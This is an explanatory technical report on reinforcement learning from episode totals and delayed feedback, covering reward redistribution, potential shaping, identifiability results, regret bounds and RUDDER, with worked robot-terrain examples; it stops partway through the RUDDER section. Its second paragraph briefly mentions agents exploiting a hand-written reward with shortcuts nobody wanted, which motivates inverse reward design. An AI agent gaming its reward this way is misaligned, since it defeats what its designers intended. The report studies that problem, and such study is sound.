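# Learning rewards from totals and delayed feedback, and how this relates to inverse reward design

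## Step rewards, totals and the problem of feedback on whole episodes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and the textbook setting assumes that the agent receives one after every action, but many real tasks don't provide rewards that often. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of molecular design, where a chemist can evaluate the target property only after the whole sequence of modifications is complete. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, where a person can rate a whole drive but might well refuse to put a number on every action in every situation. Researchers have therefore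 built methods that infer rewards for single steps from feedback on whole episodes.

A designer could instead write the step rewards by hand. But an agent may find a shortcut that scores well on the written reward and does something nobody wanted, a problem common enough that researchers study it in its own right. Inverse reward design treats the reward function the designer wrote (the proxy reward) as evidence about the reward the designer wants (the true reward), given the environment the designer had in mind. It infers the true reward from that evidence instead of assuming the proxy is correct.

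### The basic terms

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a next state with a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that depends only on the current state and action. The step reward $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. It is a Markov reward, meaning that it does not depend on earlier history. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions.

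One run from start to finish is an episode, here of $T$ steps. Its full sequence of states and actions is the trajectory $\tau$, and the total (or return) is the sum of its step rewards:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t).$$

Many formulations discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Totals below are undiscounted unless stated otherwise.

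The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the total that policy $\pi$ can expect from state $s$ onward. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. Writing $V^*$ for the value of the best policy and $\pi_k$ for the policy used in episode $k$, the regret over $K$ episodes is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V^*(s_0^k) - V^{\pi_k}(s_0^k) \right),$$

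the total value that the learner gives up while it is still learning. If the best policy expects 10 per episode and the learner's policies expect 7 on average over a hundred episodes, the regret is 300.

Efroni and colleagues use these terms to define trajectory feedback. At the end of each episode, the agent observes only the total reward and the list of states and actions it went through. In general, it can't recover the individual step rewards from that total alone.

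### Sparse, delayed and aggregated

Sparse rewards, delayed rewards and aggregated feedback are three different conditions. Papers in this area often open with the phrase "sparse and delayed rewards", as if the first two were one problem, and Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) object in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the literature often confounds them. Aggregated feedback is easy to mistake for either.

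A sparse reward is zero at nearly every step. For example, a maze might give a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. The agent still receives the correct reward at every step. The hard part is exploration, because the agent has to reach the exit before it sees a reward other than zero.

A delayed reward arrives long after the action that earned it. The standard example is the key-to-door task, where the agent must pick up a key early to open a door much later. Delayed rewards can also be frequent, as when an agent earns a commission on every sale but receives each payment a month late.

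Feedback is aggregated when one signal covers several steps. The signal may be a sum, a score or a yes/no label. Every step may have its own non-zero reward, but the learner never observes it.

End-of-episode totals are easy to confuse with sparse rewards because standard software expects a reward at every step. A total is therefore entered as a string of zeros followed by one number, exactly as a sparse reward would be. Lin, Wu and colleagues built their test tasks this way in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-trajectory Reward*. They took simulated robots that normally earn a reward at each step, replaced those rewards with zeros, and gave one episodic reward at the end. A zero in these tasks means only that no reward has come in yet, and there is a hidden step reward to recover, whereas a zero in the maze is a measurement. Some cases fit either description.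 In chess, we can say that moves have no reward of their own and only the win counts, or that the result evaluates all the moves together, and the game record doesn't show which is right.

### What late feedback costs the learner

An agent can, in principle, learn from the end-of-episode total alone, and Lin and colleagues note that doing so still leads to the best policy. But learning this way is slow, for a reason that depends on how the agent estimates values.

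Temporal-difference (TD) learning keeps a running estimate of $Q$ for each state and action. After each step it compares that estimate with the reward just received plus the estimate for the next step. The gap is the TD error,

$$\delta_t = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - Q(s_t, a_t),$$

and the learner corrects $Q(s_t,a_t)$ by a fraction $\alpha$ of it, the learning rate. Now let all estimates start at zero and let the only reward come at the end. In the first episode every TD error is zero except the last one, so only the final action's estimate changes. In the next episode the news can travel one step further back, and so on.

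Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that a state-action pair $i$ steps before the final one gets its first update only after at least $i$ further episodes. That update is $\alpha^{i+1}$ times the reward, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1, a pair ten steps before the final one first gets an update of one hundred-billionth of the reward. Eligibility traces, a standard remedy, let one reward update many earlier steps at once, but the update to a step $k$ places back is weighted by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is a decay setting below 1. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the weight fifty places back is about half a per cent.

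Monte Carlo estimation avoids this relay by averaging the totals that followed each action, so the final reward affects the first action's estimate after one episode. The estimates are noisy, because each total also includes the random variation in all later rewards. Suppose an episode has 50 steps, each step's reward varies independently with variance 1, and one first action yields 0.5 more reward on average than another without affecting anything later. Detecting that gap at two standard errors takes 32 trials of each action using first-step rewards alone, but 1,600 using totals, whose variance is 50.

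Arjona-Medina and colleagues also count how many action values a single noisy late step can disturb. This number grows exponentially with the delay at first, because each state has several possible predecessors, but only linearly once the noise has reached nearly everything.

*RUDDER* summarizes the TD result as saying that learning requires exponentially many updates, but its own experiments show a milder slowdown. In one task, only the first action affects the expected reward at the end, and the learner has solved the task once it reliably picks the right first action. When the delay rose from 10 to 40 steps, Q-learning (a TD method, here with eligibility traces) went from about 66,000 episodes to about 467,000, and Monte Carlo went from about 11,000 to about 57,000. The slowdown is serious but not exponential, since each extra ten steps multiplied Q-learning's episode count by a smaller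 factor (2.6, then 1.8, then 1.5). This is probably because the theorem is about the size of the first correction, while an agent choosing between two actions only needs to rank them correctly, which a tiny correction can be enough to do.

### The reward of a step and the credit of an action

"Which steps were good?" can mean two things. Reward estimation asks for the function $r(s,a)$, that is, what the evaluator pays for each action in each state. Credit assignment asks how much an action changed the expected outcome. Pignatelli and colleagues define it as estimating, from experience, the influence of an action on an outcome, and they list ten ways researchers have measured that influence. A common one is the advantage,

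$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

In the key-to-door task, an action's step reward can differ greatly from the credit it deserves. Suppose opening the door gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. The agent picks up the key half the time and, once it has the key, opens the door 80 per cent of the time. Picking up the key has a step reward of 0. Its action value is 0.8 and the value of standing in front of the key is 0.4, so its advantage is +0.4. If the policy changes so that the agent never walks to the door, the advantage of picking up the key drops to 0, but the reward function stays the same. An action's credit depends on the agent's policy and the environment, while its step reward is set by the task.

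Some methods in this field return the task's rewards and others return credit, and their papers don't always make clear which. Arjona-Medina and colleagues replace the end-of-episode reward with step rewards that add up to the same total (reward redistribution), and they show that the ideal redistributed reward equals, on average, the change in $Q$ from one step to the next. This is credit, because the key would get a positive reward although the task gives none for it. That is fine, and even desirable, for training an agent, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the evaluator values, or who planned to reuse the result in a building where the door is open and the key is useless.

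Ren and colleagues and Lin and colleagues use "proxy reward" for the step reward that their methods learn, but in inverse reward design the term means the reward function a designer wrote. This report calls the learned reward the "redistributed reward" below.

### Potential shaping

Even with unlimited data, different reward functions can call for the same behaviour. The best-known family comes from potential shaping, which Lin and colleagues trace to work by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, the potential, and add to each step reward the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

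$$r'(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

Over an episode the added terms telescope, since each potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[ \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) \right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential of final states is zero, shaping changes an episode's return by only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount and the best policies stay the best. Shaping also lowers every action value in a later state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$, and Lin and colleagues prove that adding any function of the state alone to the action values doesn't change the best policy. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) lists invariance first among three desirable properties of a designed reward, before interpretability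 and informativeness.

Designers use reward shaping to give an agent earlier feedback. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that shaping leaves the original delayed reward in place. A potential function could cancel that reward only by predicting it, and the learner can't yet predict it well.

The telescoping sum is a problem for anyone trying to recover rewards from totals. For example, an episode might have two steps with rewards 0 and 3, and a potential that is 0 at the start, 5 in the middle and 0 at the end. With no discounting, the shaped rewards are 5 and −2. The total is 3 in both cases, so the two reward functions can't be distinguished from the totals of such episodes, however many are collected.

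### A robot on dirt and grass

For example, a robot crosses terrain toward a target. Each step on dirt has a reward of −1, each step on grass −3, and reaching the target +10. The learner doesn't know these values. It sees which terrain the robot crossed and, at the end, the total reward.

| Trajectory | Dirt steps | Grass steps | Target reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | yes | 3 |
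| 2 | 2 | 2 | yes | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | no | −5 |

Every step has a non-zero reward, so these rewards aren't sparse, but the learner receives them late and, more importantly, only as a total. Trajectory 1 alone is consistent with the real values, but equally with dirt and grass at 0 and the target at 3, or with dirt at −2, grass at +1 and the target at 10. *SpikeCredit* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, that many step-by-step explanations are compatible with one episodic outcome.

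The learner relies on the sum assumption, which says that the observed total equals, up to noise, the sum of step rewards that each depend only on the current state and action. Ren and colleagues consider this natural when the goal is itself additive, such as the distance a robot runs, the time a journey takes or the number of products a factory makes. Without such structure, they warn, the learner may in the worst case have to try every possible trajectory, and twenty steps with two actions each allow over a million action sequences. Even with the assumption, the problem is usually ill-posed because there are far fewer totals than steps. A thousand episodes of a thousand steps each give only a thousand totals for a million steps. The robot example is easier because it has three unknown values and three totals.

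Methods for this kind of feedback can be compared by what the learner observes, what the method assumes in order to link that observation to step rewards, and what the method returns. In the robot example, the learner observes the terrain crossed and one exact total per trajectory. In other settings it may observe a noisy score, a yes/no label or a reward function somebody wrote. The method in the robot example assumes that each type of terrain has a fixed value and that these values add up to the total. A method may return the reward function itself, a measure of credit that is good enough for training, or only a policy.

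## Estimating step rewards from totals by least squares

Each crossing gives the robot's learner one equation, in which the rewards for the dirt steps, the grass steps and any target reached sum to the observed total. With enough equations, the learner can solve for the individual rewards. Efroni and colleagues generalize this idea into a method for trajectory feedback. Their model has $S$ states and $A$ actions, and every episode lasts $H$ steps (the horizon). The reward for a state-action pair is random, lies between 0 and 1, and has mean $r(s,a)$ at every step of the episode.

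### Regression on visit counts

Write $\hat d_k(s,a)$ for the number of times episode $k$ passed through a state-action pair, and $\hat V_k$ for the total at the end. Given the path, only the noise in the rewards is left, so the expected total is the sum of the mean rewards along it:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_k \mid \hat d_k] = \sum_{s,a} \hat d_k(s,a)\, r(s,a) = \hat d_k^\top r.$$

This is a linear regression, with counts as inputs, totals as outputs and the unknown rewards as coefficients. Early on there are more unknowns ($SA$ of them) than episodes, so plain least squares has many solutions. Efroni and colleagues therefore use ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients with weight $\lambda > 0$:

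$$\hat r_k = \arg\min_r \sum_{l=1}^{k} \left(\hat d_l^\top r - \hat V_l\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert r \rVert^2.$$

At the minimum the gradient is zero, which means

$$\sum_{l=1}^{k} \hat d_l \left(\hat d_l^\top r - \hat V_l\right) + \lambda r = 0,$$

and collecting the terms in $r$ gives the closed form

$$\hat r_k = A_k^{-1} Y_k, \qquad A_k = \lambda I + \sum_{l=1}^{k} \hat d_l \hat d_l^\top, \qquad Y_k = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \hat d_l \hat V_l.$$

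The matrix $A_k$ records which pairs the learner has visited and which it visited together. If two pairs always appear in the same proportion, no regression can separate their rewards. The penalty then divides the value between them in a way unrelated to what the evaluator wants.

Efroni and colleagues also bound the estimation error. Their result implies that, with high probability, every vector $x$ of visit counts satisfies

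$$\left| x^\top (\hat r_k - r) \right| \le l_k \sqrt{x^\top A_k^{-1} x},$$

where $l_k$ is of order $\sqrt{SAH}$ up to logarithmic factors. The square root is small if past episodes contained similar mixtures of pairs, and large otherwise. The guarantee is therefore good for the totals of familiar kinds of path, and can be very weak for the reward of a single step. Later methods keep the squared error on totals but replace the table of $SA$ rewards with a neural network.

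### The terrain example with three totals, and with two

For the robot, the unknowns are the rewards for dirt, grass and the target, $r_D$, $r_G$ and $r_T$. The three trajectories give

$$4r_D + r_G + r_T = 3, \qquad 2r_D + 2r_G + r_T = 2, \qquad 5r_D = -5.$$

The third equation gives $r_D = -1$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $2r_D - r_G = 1$, so $r_G = -3$. Then $r_T = 10$, and all three estimates match the real values.

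Ridge regression converges more slowly because its penalty pulls every estimate toward zero. With $\lambda = 1$ and one copy of each trajectory, it returns −0.62 for dirt, +1.08 for grass and 1.83 for the target, which is badly wrong. With a hundred copies of each, it returns −0.98, −2.62 and 9.31.

Now drop trajectory 3. The two remaining equations have a whole line of solutions:

$$r_G = 2r_D - 1, \qquad r_T = 4 - 6r_D.$$

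| Dirt | Grass | Target | Path with 8 dirt, 1 grass, target | Path with 6 dirt, no grass, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3 | 10 | −1 | 4 |
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Every row fits the two observed totals exactly. But the long detour in the fourth column is a bad choice under the first row's rewards and an excellent one under the third's, so here the ambiguity matters for behaviour. Ridge regression doesn't help. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, its solution approaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of squares, which is about +0.63 for dirt, +0.27 for grass and +0.20 for the target. A robot that planned with these rewards would expect 5.5 from the detour but actually get −1, and it would have an incentive to keep walking on dirt.

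In the last column, the path with six dirt steps has a total of 4 under every solution, although the robot has never taken it. Its counts are twice those of the first trajectory minus those of the second, so its total is twice the first total minus the second. The observed totals therefore determine this path's total, even though they don't determine any of the step rewards that add up to it.

### What unlimited totals leave open

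One more well-chosen trajectory would fix the robot's problem, but some ambiguity remains no matter how much data the learner has. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) determine exactly how much remains for several kinds of feedback. For each kind, they assume the learner has unlimited data and ask which changes to the reward function would leave all of that data the same. Unlike in the setting above, episodes can go on forever, later rewards are discounted, and a step reward $R(s,a,s')$ may also depend on the next state.

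Even if the learner observes the exact return of every possible trajectory from a starting state, it can't fully determine the rewards. Transitions that no such trajectory contains can have any reward. Potential shaping can also change the rewards without changing these returns, provided the potential is zero at every starting state.

In the simplest case, where nothing is discounted and every episode ends in a terminal state, two reward functions that agree on all totals can differ only by potential shaping. Take two routes from the start to some state $s$, and continue both in the same way to the end. The difference between the reward functions must sum to zero along each complete trajectory. The shared ending contributes the same amount to both sums, so the difference accumulated before $s$ must also be the same on both routes. Call that amount $\Phi(s)$. On a step from $s$ to $s'$, the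 reward functions then differ by $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which is potential shaping.

Fewer shapings are possible in the model of Efroni and colleagues, where the step reward depends only on the state and action. The added term must then be the same for every next state the action can lead to. The terrain example restricts shapings further, since all dirt has the same reward everywhere. Recovering step rewards from totals depends heavily on assumptions like these, which are only as good as the model's match to the evaluator.

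Weaker feedback leaves more open. Skalse and colleagues consider a person who compares two trajectories and sometimes picks the worse one, with the probability

$$P(\tau_2 \text{ preferred to } \tau_1) = \frac{e^{\beta G(\tau_2)}}{e^{\beta G(\tau_1)} + e^{\beta G(\tau_2)}}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is. They also consider a person who never errs and one who ranks lotteries (gambles over trajectories) by their expected return.

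| Feedback on full trajectories | What remains free, besides the rewards of unreachable transitions |
|---|---|
| Exact returns | Shaping with a potential of zero at all starting states |
| Error-prone comparisons | Shaping with one common potential at all starting states |
| Preferences between lotteries | The same shaping, and multiplication by any positive constant |
| Error-free ordering | At least the freedoms left by lotteries, and possibly more |

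If all trajectories start with the same potential $k$, every return is lower by $k$, and we can't detect this by comparing returns. Multiplying all rewards by 10 also keeps the returns in the same order.

An error-prone person's choices are more informative than a perfect judge's. The person makes more mistakes when two trajectories are close in value, so the error rate measures the size of the difference. With $\beta = 1$, for example, choosing one trajectory 73 per cent of the time means that its return is about 1 higher. A perfect judge always picks the better trajectory, whether it is better by 1 or by 100. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited repetitions of each question, and few real evaluators will meet these conditions.

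### When the ambiguity is harmless

An agent doesn't need the correct reward function if all the candidates lead it to act the same way. Skalse and colleagues show that in a fixed environment, most kinds of feedback are enough to compute an optimal policy for the true reward. Exact returns are enough because neither shaping nor the rewards of unreachable transitions can change which policy is best in the states the agent can reach.

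Even an error-free ordering of trajectories may not identify the best action when outcomes are random. Suppose a safe action always leads to a trajectory worth 2, while a risky action leads with equal probability to one worth 0 or one worth 3. The safe action is better on average, by 2 to 1.5. If the last trajectory were worth 10 instead of 3, the order of all three would be the same, but the risky action would be better, by 5 to 2. If every action had only one possible result, the order alone would be enough to find the best trajectory.

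A different environment may allow transitions that were unreachable before, such as those across terrain the robot has never visited, and the old totals don't constrain their rewards. Shaping still does no harm, because it preserves the best policies under any transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

Skalse and colleagues prove that feedback that depends only on action values, such as an expert's behaviour, leaves the reward even more ambiguous. If rewards can depend on the next state, a candidate reward function can raise the reward for one next state and lower it for another while keeping the action's average reward the same. If the action's transition probabilities then change, its expected reward under such a candidate can take any value. Exact returns don't have this weakness because they are totals for individual paths rather than averages over paths.

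### Choosing a policy as a linear bandit problem

So far the trajectories were simply given. In practice the learner has to choose policies while it is still learning, and pays for its bad choices in regret. Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of visits to a pair under policy $\pi$. The policy's value is then

$$V^\pi = d_\pi^\top r.$$

Choosing a policy therefore means choosing a vector $d_\pi$ and receiving a noisy measurement of its inner product with the unknown vector $r$. This is a linear bandit, a well-studied problem in which a learner repeatedly picks a vector from a given set and tries to maximize its total reward. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, it knows which vectors are available.

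A standard linear bandit algorithm would regress the totals on the chosen vectors $d_\pi$. Efroni and colleagues use the observed counts $\hat d_k$ instead, mainly because $d_\pi$ depends on the transition probabilities. A learner that has to estimate these probabilities would put inaccurate inputs into its regression, but it can count its visits without knowing anything about the environment.

The observed counts also carry more information than the expected counts. Suppose the robot's policy produces trajectory 1 half the time and trajectory 2 otherwise. Its expected counts are always 3 dirt, 1.5 grass and one target, so a regression on them has only one distinct equation and can't explain why the total is sometimes 3 and sometimes 2. A regression on the observed counts has a separate equation for each trajectory, which accounts for the difference.

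The problem is far harder when the learner sees only the total, and not its states and actions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, cite a result from *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) that the worst-case regret must then grow exponentially with $H$. All the bounds below assume that the learner sees its states and actions.

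### Optimism and Thompson sampling

The first algorithm of Efroni and colleagues is optimistic. Before each episode it picks the policy

$$\pi_k = \arg\max_\pi \left( d_\pi^\top \hat r_{k-1} + l_{k-1} \sqrt{d_\pi^\top A_{k-1}^{-1} d_\pi} \right),$$

which maximizes the estimated value plus the margin of error from the regression. A policy can win either because it looks good or because the learner knows little about it. In the robot example with two totals, the detour with eight dirt steps has a wide margin, so at some point the robot tries it. The total of −1 then settles everything, since the detour's predicted total is $4r_D + 3$, and this equals −1 only if $r_D = -1$. One poor episode has supplied the missing equation.

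With known transitions, this algorithm's regret after $K$ episodes is at most of order $SAH\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average loss per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$. However, the maximization is hard to compute because the margin depends on the whole path and doesn't split into a bonus for each step. The learner therefore can't use dynamic programming, the usual way of solving an MDP one step at a time. It has to maximize a convex function over a convex set, which is NP-hard in general.

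The second algorithm uses Thompson sampling, which replaces the explicit margin with random noise. It draws

$$\tilde r_k = \hat r_{k-1} + \xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, v_k^2 A_{k-1}^{-1}),$$

and follows the best policy for $\tilde r_k$. The noise is large for combinations of pairs that the learner has measured poorly, so from time to time those look attractive and the learner tries them. Since $\tilde r_k$ is an ordinary step reward, dynamic programming works again. The regret bound rises to $(SA)^{3/2} H \sqrt K$, a factor of $\sqrt{SA}$ more.

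If the transitions are also unknown, a third algorithm, UCBVI-TS, estimates them from observed frequencies and adds a bonus of about $H/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$ to each state-action pair, where $n(s,a)$ counts past visits. This bonus can be assigned to single steps because the learner observes every transition individually, so only the reward needs the random noise. The regret is of order $S^2 A^{3/2} H^{3/2} \sqrt K$ if $SA \ge H$.

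Each episode takes about $(SA)^3 + S^2A(H+A)$ operations, most of them to draw the noise. With 100 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, drawing the noise takes on the order of a billion operations, while planning takes about eleven million. Efroni and colleagues therefore propose a variant that updates $A_k$ only when its determinant has grown by a chosen factor. The number of updates then grows logarithmically with the number of episodes, and the regret barely changes for reasonable choices of the factor.

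Efroni and colleagues also mention an approach that skips reward estimation. Policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE use only the total reward of each episode to adjust the policy directly, making the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. These methods can require exponentially many episodes in $H$ when good behaviour is hard to find by chance. They conjecture that an exploration bonus would fix this, but do not prove it.

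Low regret doesn't show that the learner has found the step rewards. Regret depends only on the values $d_\pi^\top r$, which are the same for all reward functions that agree on every total. The learner can also keep regret low by no longer visiting paths that are very likely poor, but its estimates for the pairs on those paths then stop improving. Someone who wants to interpret the estimated rewards or reuse them elsewhere needs trajectories chosen for that purpose.

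### Rewards that change between episodes

Estimating $r$ by regression requires $r$ to stay the same across episodes. *Online Markov Decision Processes with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption and lets an adversary choose a new loss function (a reward with the sign reversed) for every episode. Regret then compares the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight. The paper's algorithm still achieves regret that grows with $\sqrt K$, and it runs in polynomial time even when the transitions are unknown.

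Their algorithm treats the problem as a linear bandit in which the chosen vectors are distorted. The learner picks visit frequencies that are possible under its current estimate of the transitions, but the real environment produces somewhat different ones. The learner re-estimates the transitions whenever its visits to some state-action pair at some step have doubled. The proof bounds the total distortion, but the resulting bound, of order $H^5 S^6 A^{5/2} \sqrt K$, grows quickly with $H$, $S$ and $A$.

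Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, get much closer to the best possible result by not estimating step losses at all. They define $U^\pi_h(s,a)$ as the expected loss over the whole episode, given that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The usual action value counts only the loss from step $h$ onward. The two differ by the expected loss before step $h$, and an action can't affect what came before it. So $U$ and $Q$ rank the actions in any state identically, and the learner can estimate $U$ from totals alone:

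$$\hat U_h(s,a) = \frac{\mathbb{1}\{s_h = s,\, a_h = a\}}{\mu_h(s,a)} \sum_{h'=1}^{H} \ell_{h'}(s_{h'}, a_{h'}).$$

Here $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy visits the state-action pair at step $h$, and $\ell$ is the loss. Dividing by $\mu_h(s,a)$ compensates for pairs the policy seldom visits. The algorithm adds a small constant to the denominator to keep the estimate from varying too much, then shifts probability in each state toward actions with lower estimated loss. It returns a policy but no step rewards.

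With known transitions, the regret is of order $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$, plus a term $H^3\sqrt K$ that is smaller when $SA \ge H^2$. Lancewicki and Mansour prove a matching lower bound. In their hard case, the first step sends the agent to a random state, where it stays for the rest of the episode and faces a separate choice at every step. The agent sees only the total loss, so the other choices obscure the effect of each one. A learner that sees every individual loss can achieve regret of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$ in the same setting. Hiding the individual losses therefore increases the regret by a factor of $H$ here, or 100 for episodes of 100 steps.

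With unknown transitions, the regret bound is $H^3 S\sqrt{AK}$. This matches the best bound for this family of algorithms even when every loss is visible, but it is a factor of $H\sqrt S$ above the lower bound, and nobody has closed that gap.

Treating the evaluator as an adversary is pessimistic in most cases. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) gives a single algorithm that works whether the losses are adversarial or come from a fixed distribution, without requiring advance information about which. For known transitions, its regret over $K$ episodes grows with $\sqrt K$ in the adversarial case and only with $\log K$ in the fixed-distribution case. The logarithmic bound adds up terms of the form $\log K / \Delta(s,a)$, where the gap $\Delta(s,a)$ is how much worse an action is than the best one in that state, so the bound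 is useful only when the gaps aren't too small. For a single action with a gap of 0.01, the term is about 920 after ten thousand episodes, while $\sqrt K$ is only 100.

### Too many states to count

A table with an entry for every state is impractical when the states are camera images. Cassel, Luo and colleagues (2024) instead assume in *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* that rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features of the state and action. Their regression replaces visit counts with the features seen at each step, so it has $dH$ unknowns regardless of the number of states.

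Planning is harder here because the estimated transition model may contain negative probabilities, and values can grow very large over a long episode. The standard remedy is to cut off values outside the possible range, but this biases the random noise that Thompson sampling relies on. Cassel and colleagues use a looser, symmetric cut-off. In each episode, they draw several noise vectors and use the one that gives the highest estimated value. A single draw is optimistic only with some constant probability, but with a number of draws proportional to $\log K$, at least one is almost certainly optimistic. Their algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt{d^5 H^7 K}$.

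When the transitions are known, Liu and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds of order $d\sqrt{HK}$. Their algorithm chooses policies to measure the worst-measured combination of rewards as well as possible.

### Why the bounds don't form a ranking

Efroni and colleagues left open whether known transitions allow a regret below $SA\sqrt{HK}$, the general rate for linear bandits of this size. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, reach $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$, which they call asymptotically nearly optimal. If step rewards are on the same scale in both results, this is lower whenever $SA > H^2$. It doesn't contradict the lower bound of Liu and colleagues. A table of $SA$ pairs is a linear model with $d = SA$, but their bound concerns the hardest linear problems, which may not include tables.

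Lancewicki and Mansour's lower bound, $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$, is larger than Zhang and colleagues' upper bound by a factor of $\sqrt H$, which is ten for episodes of 100 steps. Both bounds can hold, probably because the noise differs between the two settings. In a fixed MDP with independent reward noise at each step, the errors partly cancel and the total varies by about $\sqrt H$. An adversary can move all the losses of an episode up or down together, so the total varies by about $H$.

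| Work | Rewards or losses | Transitions | Regret in the work's own units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, optimistic | Fixed, same at every step | Known | $SAH\sqrt K$ |
| Efroni and colleagues, UCBVI-TS | Fixed, same at every step | Unknown | $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed | Unknown | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ |
| Cassel and colleagues | Fixed, linear, vary by step | Unknown | $\sqrt{d^5H^7K}$ |
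| Liu and colleagues | Fixed, linear, same at every step | Known | $d\sqrt{HK}$ |
| Lancewicki and Mansour | Adversarial, vary by step | Known | $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ |
| Lancewicki and Mansour | Adversarial, vary by step | Unknown | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}$ |
| Ito and colleagues | Adversarial, episode total at most 1 | Known | $\sqrt{SAHK}$ |

If rewards and transitions may vary with the step number, the same state at two different steps is in effect two states, so $S$ becomes $SH$. Lancewicki and Mansour make this substitution in the UCBVI-TS bound, which increases it by a factor of $H^2$, from $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K$ to $S^2A^{3/2}H^{7/2}\sqrt K$.

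The last row uses a different scale from the two above it, which makes it look much better. The other papers limit the loss of each step to 1, but Ito and colleagues limit the loss of a whole episode to 1, so they divide earlier bounds by $H$ before comparing. They also count a state separately for each step at which it can occur, so their $S$ already contains a factor of $H$. After both conversions, Lancewicki and Mansour's $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ becomes $\sqrt{SAHK}$, the same as Ito and colleagues' bound.

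## RUDDER: rewarding changes in the predicted total

RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network to predict an episode's total reward while the episode is still going on. At each step, it rewards the agent for the change in that prediction. Unlike regression on visit counts, it doesn't need to assume that every state-action pair has its own reward and that these rewards add up to the total.

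### From predictions to rewards

The predictor is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward in memory cells. After each step it estimates the total for the whole episode from the states and actions so far. Write $g_t$ for the estimate after step $t$. The redistributed reward is

$$\tilde r_t = g_t - g_{t-1}, \qquad g_{-1} = 0.$$

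If a three-step episode has a total of 1 and the predictions are 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0, the redistributed rewards are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, which sum to 1. The second step gets the most because success became likely there. The first step's 0.2 is harder to interpret, since it includes whatever the network would have predicted before the agent acted. If the average episode scores 0.2, the first action made no difference.

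The differences always sum to the last prediction, which may not be the actual total. RUDDER therefore adds a correction,

$$c = G(\tau) - g_{T-1},$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the actual total and $T$ the number of steps. If the episode above had scored only 0.8, the correction would be −0.2. The learner can receive it as one extra reward after the last step, or in equal parts at every step, which would change the three rewards to about 0.13, 0.63 and 0.03.

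A prediction can be wrong because the network is inaccurate or because the outcome is random, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that early in training the learner can't distinguish the two. Randomness is harmless on average. If the agent has a 90 per cent chance of a reward of 1 after its last action, and the network predicts 0.9, the correction is +0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 otherwise, which averages to zero. An inaccurate network does more harm, because the correction then puts part of the reward back at the end of the episode, so that part is delayed again.

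### Getting the network to notice events early

The network learns from finished episodes, with the actual total as the target at every step. If it were trained only on its last prediction, it could ignore everything before the final state, because that state often shows the result (a game screen may show the score). It could then put all the reward on the last step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem.

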